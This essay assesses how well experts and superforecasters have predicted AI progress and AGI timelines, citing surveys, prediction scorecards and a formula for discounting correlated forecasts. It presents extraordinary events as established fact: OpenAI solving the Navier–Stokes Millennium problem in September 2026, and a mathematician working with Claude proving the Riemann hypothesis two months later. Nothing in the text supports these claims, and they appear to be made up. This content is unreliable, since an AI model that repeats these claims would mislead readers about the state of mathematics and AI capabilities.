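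Many researchers agree with the public about the pace of AI development. More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This view is about what companies should do, and is compatible with almost any forecast of when AGI will arrive.

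### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million awards. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Two months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

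LEAP's experts came closer but were still far from confident. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less.

Todd found the same pattern in other forecasts from the past 18 months:

- Most LEAP members expected AI to handle software tasks of about three hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. A model reached that level in the spring, before the panel's survey had even closed.
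- Todd's own forecast for a hard programming test, 23 percent by the end of 2026, was well above the panel's average. AI had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on growth and employment so far. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some interest in finding the sceptics wrong, but he also counts his own wrong forecasts.

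The leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. In the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90 percent of code.

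The two scorecards conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's prediction had not come true by its 2025 deadline, but by September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code. For his own company, his date was about a year too early, which is within Todd's range. Highly publicized predictions are also more likely to be extreme, so a list of them will contain many failures. Most of the forecasts that proved too cautious were about tests and mathematics, while three of the four that proved too bold were about jobs, as one would expect if AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers.

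In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later. Success at forecasting scores doesn't show who is right about human-level AI, because two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much further AI has to go.

### How far opinion has moved

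Almost all forecasts have moved to earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus estimate was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecasting model, based on the computing power of the brain, gave a median of around 2050 in 2020. Similar models with newer data give central estimates of around 2030.

Individual experts change their minds more slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast by LEAP's experts for the level AI will reach on the Technological Richter Scale rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Some forecasters have also revised their views in both directions. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and a year later his group was forecasting superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

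In an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the forecast. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 24 years ahead, and so is LEAP's date of 2050. This could be a coincidence, or it could mean that many people answer "about a generation from now" when they don't know.

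### How much weight expert belief can bear

Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because surveys, markets and models all show it. But these sources are less independent than they look, because forecasters read the same news, use the same chatbots and often know one another. Sarma and colleagues concede that this can produce shared errors.

By a standard formula, n forecasts whose errors have a correlation of c are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, the forecasts of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey would be worth only about three independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but even a modest one makes a very large survey much less informative than its size suggests.

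No one can check who is good at predicting AGI, because it happens at most once. Sarma and colleagues rate the direction of the shift as a robust signal, but specific dates and economic forecasts as weak ones. Their review blurs the definitions used in different surveys, and language models wrote most of its first draft, but their judgement fits the evidence well.

Expert opinion is therefore most useful as evidence against certainty. A broad panel gives AGI an 80 percent chance this century and about a 20 percent chance by 2039, which is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility or plan around a single date. The panel's forecast can't show whether Amodei's date is better, because experts have often expected capabilities to arrive later than they did, and companies have often expected them to be put to use sooner than they were. Expert opinion is weakest on medicine, economic growth and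 war, because the people who know most about AI seldom know those fields well, and few doctors, economists or generals have had reason to study superintelligence.
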